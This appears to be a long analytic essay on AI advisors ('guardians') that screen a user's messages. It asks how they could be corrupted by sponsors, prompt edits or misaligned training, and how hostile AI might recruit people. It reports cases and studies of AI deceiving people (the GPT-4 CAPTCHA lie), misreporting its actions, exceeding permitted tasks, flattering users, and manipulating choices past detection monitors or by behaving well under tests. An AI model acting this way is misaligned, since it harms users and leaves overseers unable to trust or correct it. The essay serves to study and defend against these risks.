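A compromised guardian would already know what the organiser needed five weeks to learn. It has read her letters, so it knows which causes move her and which evenings she finds hardest. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the personal, human-like features that make an assistant useful also leave people open to inappropriate influence. The guardian also controls what reaches her. If the charity wrote to warn people about the organiser, the guardian could file the letter as junk, and she would have no reason to look for it. If she became suspicious anyway, she would ask the guardian for advice.

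Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the organiser is honest. If her guardian approves 95% of honest strangers and only 10% of fraudsters, its approval should raise her confidence in him to about 90%. If he has paid the provider to approve him, the approval is no evidence that he is honest, but she doesn't know that, so her confidence still rises to about 90%. Without a guardian she would have stayed at 50% and might have rung the charity.

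### Four ways an advisor can turn against its user

The clearest precedent for a provider putting its commercial interests ahead of its users involves Avast, a British antivirus company. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of collecting customers' browsing records through its antivirus software and browser extensions since at least 2014. From 2014 to 2020 a subsidiary, Jumpshot, sold those records to more than 100 third parties. Avast had advertised its desktop software as a way to "shield your privacy". The records revealed people's health worries, religious beliefs, politics and finances. Avast said it had made the records anonymous, but according to the complaint they carried a unique identifier for each browser, and some of Jumpshot's products let clients track particular people.

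The Record reports that one buyer of the browsing data, the advertising group Omnicom, paid about $2 million a year. Avast settled for $16.5 million, and in June 2024 the FTC finalized an order banning the company from selling browsing data for advertising.

Avast sold its customers' data, but the FTC did not accuse it of steering their decisions. A guardian's provider could do both. The steering might work well, since in the bookshop experiment a chatbot told to push sponsored books nearly tripled the share of readers who chose one. Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them swap their book for a dollar. In the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 points, from roughly a third. Perhaps the steering had done them little harm. But the result suggests that users' complaints won't expose a disloyal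 advisor, because learning who influenced a choice leads few people to abandon it.

Anyone who can edit an assistant's settings, including its owner, can steer it politically. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message, to require a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process.

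The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February and has since published Grok's system prompts. Publishing them did not prevent another incident in July, described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), after which xAI removed a directive from the prompt.

None of these reports shows that Musk ordered the changes. The incidents do show that a few lines of text can change what a chatbot tells everyone who uses it, within hours and without retraining. The May change was clumsy, and people noticed it because South Africa has nothing to do with baseball. An instruction to mention one party's scandals slightly more often than the other's would be much harder to notice.

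An advisor can also become disloyal without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. No test before launch measured flattery. The update did well in automated tests and the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

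A guardian trained on the bookkeeper's ratings could come round to the organiser's side in the same way, without a bribe.

The evidence is thinnest for advisors with misaligned goals. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but sometimes turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems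 did not name.

This doesn't show that the model would have advised users against their interests, but a guardian with the same faults would be hard to supervise. The bookkeeper, or a relative she trusts, would check on it by reading its log of what it had hidden, delayed or approved, and they couldn't rely on that log if the guardian misreported its own actions.

The four problems took very different lengths of time to discover. OpenAI found Astra's faults before release, Grok's outburst in May lasted a few hours, and the flattering ChatGPT lasted a few days. Avast's sales went on for about six years. Anyone could see from the chatbots' answers that something was wrong, but nothing on an Avast customer's screen revealed the sales. A guardian that quietly favoured one charity or bank would probably be more like the Avast case.

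### How far people follow an advisor that works against them

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people considered a series of invented decisions about either money or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. One group had an honest agent, a second had an agent with a hidden aim, such as selling them an unsuitable product, and a third had an agent with a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

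In the personal decisions, people switched to a harmful option 42% of the time after talking to the agent with only a hidden aim, compared with 13% after talking to the honest one. In the financial decisions, they switched about 61% of the time after talking to the agent with a hidden aim. The study gives both 28% and 36% for the honest agent, but the gap is large with either figure. The honest agent also moved people to the best financial option 32% of the time, compared with 5% for the agent with a hidden aim.

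The psychological tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched. A company might therefore be able to turn its assistant against its users with one instruction about what to sell and no experts in manipulation. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants called the agent with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 98% for the honest agent. Participants had no real money at stake, which may have made them careless, and Sabour and colleagues screened out vulnerable volunteers, who might have been easier to mislead.

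Another AI could monitor a conversation for signs of manipulation, but those signs may be a poor guide to harm. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some versions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benevolent. Scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Models asked to predict the change in belief directly did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which account for only 9 to 25% of the variation. A monitor that looked for manipulative phrasing could therefore flag conversations that left beliefs unchanged and miss ones that changed them a lot.

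*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested AI assistants on language models playing users with assigned personalities. The simulated users faced eight decisions, from what to have for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. About a fifth of the assistants had malicious instructions to lead the user to a decision that went against the user's goals. In some runs the assistant wrote a plan first, and in some it could adjust its recommendation once after the user replied. The table shows how often users accepted the malicious advice.

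| | One recommendation | One recommendation and one adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 2% | 6% |
| Plan written beforehand | 15% | 36% |

Users often noticed and rejected advice that openly opposed their goals. The assistants with a plan tended to agree with the user first, then stress the risks of what the user wanted, and then suggest something else. This was a small hackathon project, and language models are imperfect stand-ins for people, so the increases are more informative than the percentages. One extra exchange more than doubled acceptance, and a guardian would have thousands of exchanges with its user.

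Pi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could identify the malicious assistants. When it had to answer yes or no, it missed 73% of them. It caught about half of those giving financial advice but fewer than one in five of those giving career advice. When it instead scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers used a low threshold of 2, it missed only 20%. But the share of honest assistants it wrongly flagged rose from about 0.2% to 2%, based on the study's counts. The researchers also seem to have chosen the threshold on the same conversations, which would make the result look better than it is.

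Some people already hand over their judgement to assistants that have no hidden aim. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate whether 1.5 million conversations with Claude could leave someone with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases of false beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

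The individual patterns are more worrying than the averages. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users had the AI write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and tell them to wait three or four hours before replying. They seem to have sent the messages almost unchanged. Some users later regretted sending AI-written messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderate or severe also had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual, which fits what happened at OpenAI.

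Two of the study's four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next, and it can't show what a hostile assistant would achieve. But the bookkeeper would talk to her guardian mostly about the subjects where the rates were highest.

### Loyalty laws, audits and open models

A law could hold whoever runs a guardian to the fiduciary duty discussed at the Loyal Agents workshop. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for companies that hold personal data, which he calls information fiduciaries. Such a duty might go further than the FTC's complaint against Avast, which rested largely on what the company had promised its customers and failed to tell them. The case would have been much weaker if Avast had described the sales clearly and customers had clicked "agree". The FTC's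 order lets Avast sell browsing data from other companies' products if consumers expressly consent. A duty of loyalty could forbid such a sale even with consent, because few people know what they are agreeing to.

Enforcement would be slow and the penalties might be small. The FTC acted ten years after the sales began, and the $16.5 million settlement equals about eight years of fees from Omnicom, one of more than 100 buyers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, had argued against Balkin's idea in a 2019 article with David Pozen, partly because a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders.

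The law would also need a way to decide what the user's interests are. People who tried the flattering version of ChatGPT liked it, and OpenAI could have pointed to their ratings as evidence that it was serving them. A legal duty binds only companies that a court can reach, so it would not stop a criminal group that gives away fake advisors.

Enforcing a duty of loyalty requires showing that the advice was biased. This is a job for outside auditors, who, unlike users, can ask the same question thousands of times. Suppose an auditor compares a guardian's advice with and without a sponsor. If sponsorship raises the share of conversations that end with the sponsor's product from 20% to 61%, as in the bookshop, the auditor would need about 20 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it raises the share only from 20% to 25%, the auditor would need about 1,100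 of each. One person could never notice a bias that small, but over millions of users it would be worth a lot to the sponsor.

Audits have three main weaknesses:

- **Access.** Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing these systems is difficult without their objectives, constraints and logs, which the provider holds.
- **Timing.** The proposed Avast order, as the law firm Willkie (2024) summarises it, required an outside assessment within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Grok's instructions changed overnight.
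- **Scope.** An audit finds only what it looks for. OpenAI ran many tests on its April update, but none of them measured flattery.

A dishonest provider, or a misaligned model, could also behave well whenever it recognised a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests.

If the bookkeeper's guardian ran on a fixed copy of an open model, nobody could suddenly change its advice. Researchers could also test that exact copy and publish what they found. But nobody can yet reliably detect hidden loyalties by inspecting a model's billions of weights, so its makers could have trained it to favour certain products without leaving an obvious trace. A fixed copy also gets no updates about new kinds of fraud. And the bookkeeper is unlikely to run a model herself, so she would have to trust whoever ran it for her.

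Schneier's separate data store would help against a guardian working from false records, but much less against one that had accurate records and a reason to misuse them.

### A second advisor from another maker

The bookkeeper could also ask a guardian from a different company before she does anything that would be hard to undo. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to fail on the same occasions. If each misses a fraud with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), then the chance that both miss it is

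p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each fails 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | If one has failed, the other also fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the two guardians fail independently, adding the second cuts the share of frauds that get through from 10% to 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to 5.5%, which is half the reduction.

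Whether two guardians fail independently depends on the cause. Two companies are unlikely to share a sponsor or an owner with strong political opinions. But two apps with different names may run on the same underlying model. Many companies also train on users' ratings, so their models may share a tendency to agree with the user. And if the organiser has forged a letter from the charity, it may fool both guardians.

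In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues used models from five makers and found no significant differences in how well they pushed the sponsored books. A model from another maker would therefore protect the bookkeeper only if the shop, or whoever was giving the instructions, did not also control it.

The calculation assumes that both guardians are honest but fallible. If someone has paid her first guardian's provider to approve the organiser, that guardian will miss the fraud every time. An honest second guardian would miss it 10% of the time, so the chance that the fraud gets through falls from 100% to 10%. A second guardian therefore reduces the risk more when the first has been corrupted than when it only makes ordinary mistakes.

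She also needs to know what to do when the two guardians disagree. If their failures were independent, exactly one would catch the fraud 18% of the time. If she then believed whichever was more reassuring, the second guardian would be useless. She could instead make it a rule to wait whenever either one objects, but if each wrongly objected to 5% of honest payments, she would have to wait for nearly 10% of them, instead of 5% with one guardian.

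The second guardian must also read the original messages, because a compromised guardian could leave the important part out of a summary. But two companies would then hold her private correspondence, and either could do what Avast did. She could limit that risk by showing the second guardian only the messages about a payment, or by using a data store like Schneier's to control what each guardian sees.

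A person, such as her nephew, could do the same job. He might also be wrong about the organiser, but he would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, and nobody could change his loyalties by editing a prompt.

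## People without a guardian, and recruitment by hostile AI

The bookkeeper has a guardian, and she could also ask her nephew. Most people a persuader could write to have no guardian, and some have nobody to ask. How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. A fraudster wants money, so every protected person reduces his income, but a hostile AI might need only a few people to lend it bank accounts, collect parcels or let it into a computer system, and almost anyone willing would do.

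### Why partial coverage may not be enough

Suppose a hostile AI approaches 100 million people and 1 in 100,000 agrees to help, which gives it 1,000 recruits. If guardians reach a share c of those people and stop a share e of the attempts on their users, the number of recruits left is

1,000 × (1 − c × e).

With guardians that reach 60% of people and stop 90% of attempts, 460 recruits remain. The table gives other combinations.

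| Share of people with a guardian | Guardian stops 50% of attempts | Stops 90% | Stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 820 | 802 |
| 60% | 700 | 460 | 406 |
| 90% | 550 | 190 | 109 |
| 99% | 505 | 109 | 20 |

Getting below 10 recruits requires c × e to exceed 99%, so even if everyone had a guardian, it would have to stop more than 99% of attempts. Guardians are far less effective than this. The one that Wachowiak and colleagues tested on real people cut a persuader's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. If all 100 million people had that guardian, about 465 would still be recruited. A fraudster who lost more than half his income might give up, but a hostile AI that needed ten helpers would still have more than enough.

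The rate of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If people agreed as rarely as they bought from the pharmacy spam that Kanich and colleagues studied, 100 million approaches would yield only eight recruits, even without guardians. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 46,000 recruits even with guardians.

The formula also assumes that willing people are as likely as anyone else to have a guardian. If only 30% of them had one, there would be 730 recruits instead of 460. It also holds the number of approaches fixed, but a hostile AI could still get 1,000 recruits by writing to 217 million people instead of 100 million. If it could tell who had a guardian, perhaps from delayed replies, it could skip those people. With 60% coverage, more than two billion adults would still have no guardian, so it could get its 1,000 recruits by writing to 100 million of them.

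Giving guardians to only some people helps more when useful recruits are rare. Suppose that without guardians 1,000 people would be willing to help a hostile AI, and that on average 1 in 1,000 willing people has the right job or skill. The AI would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one useful recruit. If guardians reduced the number of willing people to 460, the chance would fall to about 37%. People with dangerous access, such as laboratory staff or bank employees who release payments, are a small group whom their employers can identify. An employer could give all of them guardians and require a second person's approval for anything serious.

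Guardians could also protect people who don't have one by reporting suspicious approaches. Suppose guardians cover 60% of people, and 1 in 10,000 approaches to a protected person leads to a report. If investigators needed 100 reports to recognise and shut down the campaign, it would have reached about 1.7 million people by then and gained about eight recruits instead of 460.

This assumes that the hostile AI approaches people one after another and that investigators can connect the reports. The AI could instead write to everyone on the same day, under thousands of names. But if it needed weeks to win people over, as the organiser did, the messaging company could still warn everyone those accounts had written to, whether or not they had a guardian.

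### Who lacks protection

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That is about one for every five of the world's roughly 5.9 billion adults, although some users are teenagers. Chatbot use is a rough guide to who would find a guardian easy to adopt, but a guardian differs from a chatbot in that it has to act without being asked.

Older Americans are much less likely to use ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 use it, compared with 55% of those aged 30 to 49, 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those 65 or older. The share in the oldest group was 4% in 2023, though Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) adds that 51% of adults in the same survey used no chatbot, and that most of these were 50 or older.

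Some people avoid chatbots because they dislike AI, but that dislike probably does not explain the age gap. In every age group, between 61% and 65% told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI is advancing too quickly, so younger people share the worry and use chatbots anyway. Education also seems to matter. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing guide, cites a Brookings analysis that found 57% of Americans had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 67% of those with a university degree.

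The differences between countries are larger. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. It reports that this gap of 12.1 percentage points was up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025.

Microsoft bases these estimates on usage data from its own products, adjusted for people who use other companies' systems. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft puts use in the United States at 31.3%, while a Pew survey that asked people whether they ever use a chatbot found 49%.

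Poverty and language both help explain why some people lack a guardian. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing needed to use AI. It also finds lower adoption in countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Weak language skills would hurt a guardian more than a chatbot, because a guardian has to judge how strangers write as well as answer questions. The language gap can shrink, though. Microsoft partly credits better Asian-language models for recent growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan.

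Price would exclude more people. The press reported in 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT users paid for it, and a guardian that reads everything all day would cost more to run than a chatbot that answers occasional questions. *Guardian Angels* proposes starting with users such as chief executives and researchers and reaching others as the product improves. A free guardian would need another source of income, and a sponsor could pay to influence its advice. However, a cheap guardian might be good enough, since the weakest guardians did nearly as well as the strongest in the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues.

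Some people would refuse a guardian even if it were free and excellent. Forethought proposes an AI coach that helps users examine their own thinking, but says the people who would gain most from it may be among the least likely to adopt it. Users need to be open to change before they start, and many of those who would benefit have fixed beliefs. Forethought is particularly concerned about decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories, whose blind spots affect everyone else.

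Forethought does not make this argument about its guardian angel, but it partly applies there too. Someone who is sure that nobody could fool him has little reason to install a guardian, and if he works at an AI lab, a hostile AI would particularly want to recruit him.

### Chatbot personas that people spread

The best-known case of people working on behalf of an AI system began in 2025. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a personality in their chatbot. She calls these personalities "Spiral Personas" because their writing keeps returning to spirals. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, nearly all involving GPT-4o. Other models could keep a persona going, but GPT-4o seemed to be the only one that produced them unprompted.

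Many of the users then started a project for the persona. Some wrote or shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and found that about half worked. Other users shared "spores", files describing one persona so that someone can recreate it later, often on another company's model. Sometimes the chatbot itself suggested this. Users also ran discussion forums and posted long manifestos, some explicitly intended for the training data of future models.

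CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that about 30% of cases led to a project, but does not show the basis for this. Lopez studied only people who posted publicly, so her account cannot show how common the personas are among chatbot users. Heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to her the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group. Critics add that some users may value these texts as art or fiction without believing anything false about them.

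Lopez compares the personas to parasites, but says that parasites need not intend harm. Like a chain letter, a persona will spread further if it happens to make its users share it. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, calls the early discussion mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison would predict. Even so, the early discussion shows that some people will do months of unpaid work for a chatbot that nobody designed to recruit them.

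Partial coverage works much better against something that spreads from person to person. Suppose each person who takes up a persona passes it on to two others. Without guardians, the number of new users doubles at each step. If guardians reach 60% of people and stop 90% of attempts, each user passes it on to only 0.92 others on average (2 × 0.46), so the spread dies out. Vaccination can likewise end an epidemic without reaching everyone. But the calculation assumes that people with and without guardians mix freely, while Lopez's users gathered in their own forums, where guardians would probably be rare.

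### AI systems that hire people

An AI system can also pay for help. OpenAI's 2023 report on the safety of GPT-4 describes a test in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had set the task, and a researcher carried out the model's steps in the browser.

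RentAHuman, a website that lets software post jobs and pay people to do them, opened in February 2026. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called it "probably just a gimmick" and described an AI offering $100 to anyone who would hold a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that an AI agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

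The site's own figures make it look busier than it is. Semafor counted more than 11,000 job ads, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. The homepage claimed 12,049, the total number of workers those 303 listings could take on. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found 980 listings at the end of May and almost none on two rival sites.

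Nobody knows how many of the listings came from an AI acting alone. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 to software connections rather than the ordinary website. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, though a person may have started the program. Workers could not tell either, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software. Three months later, 72 of the 779 genuine task listings that YeckehZaare analysed had a label naming an agent or bot, but they were posted under only 20 names, and such labels are weak evidence.

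Mehta and Deshkumar sorted 35 of the listings into six kinds of abuse. One listing, similar to the organiser's second request, offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Seven others had people phone a public library and send the answers to a program, apparently without anyone reviewing the answers. The median price across all listings was $25 per worker.

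Many people were willing to work. The median listing drew 29 applications, while requesters filled fewer than 1% of the places on offer. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), an Ars Technica reporter earned nothing. A hostile AI might therefore find helpers for harmless-looking errands far more easily than the rate of 1 in 100,000 suggests. It could divide a harmful plan into errands, so that one person photographs a building, another calls its reception desk and a third collects a parcel. It would not need to persuade any of them, and a detector that looked for flattery or false urgency would find nothing wrong with the ads. This scenario is hypothetical, and neither study of the site found a case of it.

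The AI agent that pressured a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test came closer to recruiting someone for a harmful purpose, but it was pursuing a task its testers had set. There seems to be no documented case of an AI system choosing its own goal and then searching for people to help achieve it. The arithmetic above also assumes a patient search among millions of strangers, but the known cases involve a chatbot's existing users, people who answered an ad, or a single target.

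### Ways to widen coverage

A guardian that people have to find, pay for and set up will not reach most of those who need it. Three other approaches would reach more of them.

| Approach | Who gets protection | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default in phones and mail | Anyone with a recent phone or a large mail provider | Messages and calls that pass through it | A few companies' mistakes and interests affect everyone |
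| Public provision | Anyone who accepts the offer | Much the same as a private guardian | People may distrust the government, sometimes with reason |
| Checks by banks and job sites | Every customer, with nothing to install | Payments, borrowed accounts and hired errands | No effect on opinions, cash or unpaid favours |

Turning advisors on by default would probably reach the most additional people soonest, since defaults made spam filtering nearly universal. Forethought likewise recommends building its tools into software people already use. But Apple and Google write the operating systems for nearly all smartphones, so they would decide which countries and languages came first. Older and cheaper phones may also be unable to run an AI model, in which case private messages would have to go to a company's servers.

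A government could pay for guardians in languages that companies neglect and for people who cannot afford one. Singapore offers a free app, ScamShield, that checks suspicious messages and blocks calls from known scam numbers, although people still have to install it. The Washington residents whom Pentland's group consulted wanted an AI to defend them against the city, so they could hardly rely on the city to run it. A government could avoid this conflict by letting each person choose a guardian from several independent providers and paying for it.

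Banks protect people who would never accept a guardian. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to question a first payment to a stranger. The bookkeeper's own bank could also notice that a retired customer had begun receiving money from strangers and passing it on within hours.

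Sites like RentAHuman could do something similar. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any job that moves the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They would do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after studying these and a careful poster could reword an ad. The false-alarm count is also hard to check, because it implies that 51 of the flagged listings were abusive, while the six categories contain only 35. The site could at least tell workers when software had posted a job.

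If these protections fail independently, the shares of recruits they miss multiply. If guardians left 460 recruits, and banks then stopped 70% of the favours that involved money, 138 would remain. The other checks would together have to stop about 98% of the 460 to leave fewer than 10. They would do little about people like Lopez's users, who wrote manifestos and ran forums unpaid, because no bank or job site handles such favours. Someone who sees the chatbot as a friend is also unlikely to want a guardian that questions it.
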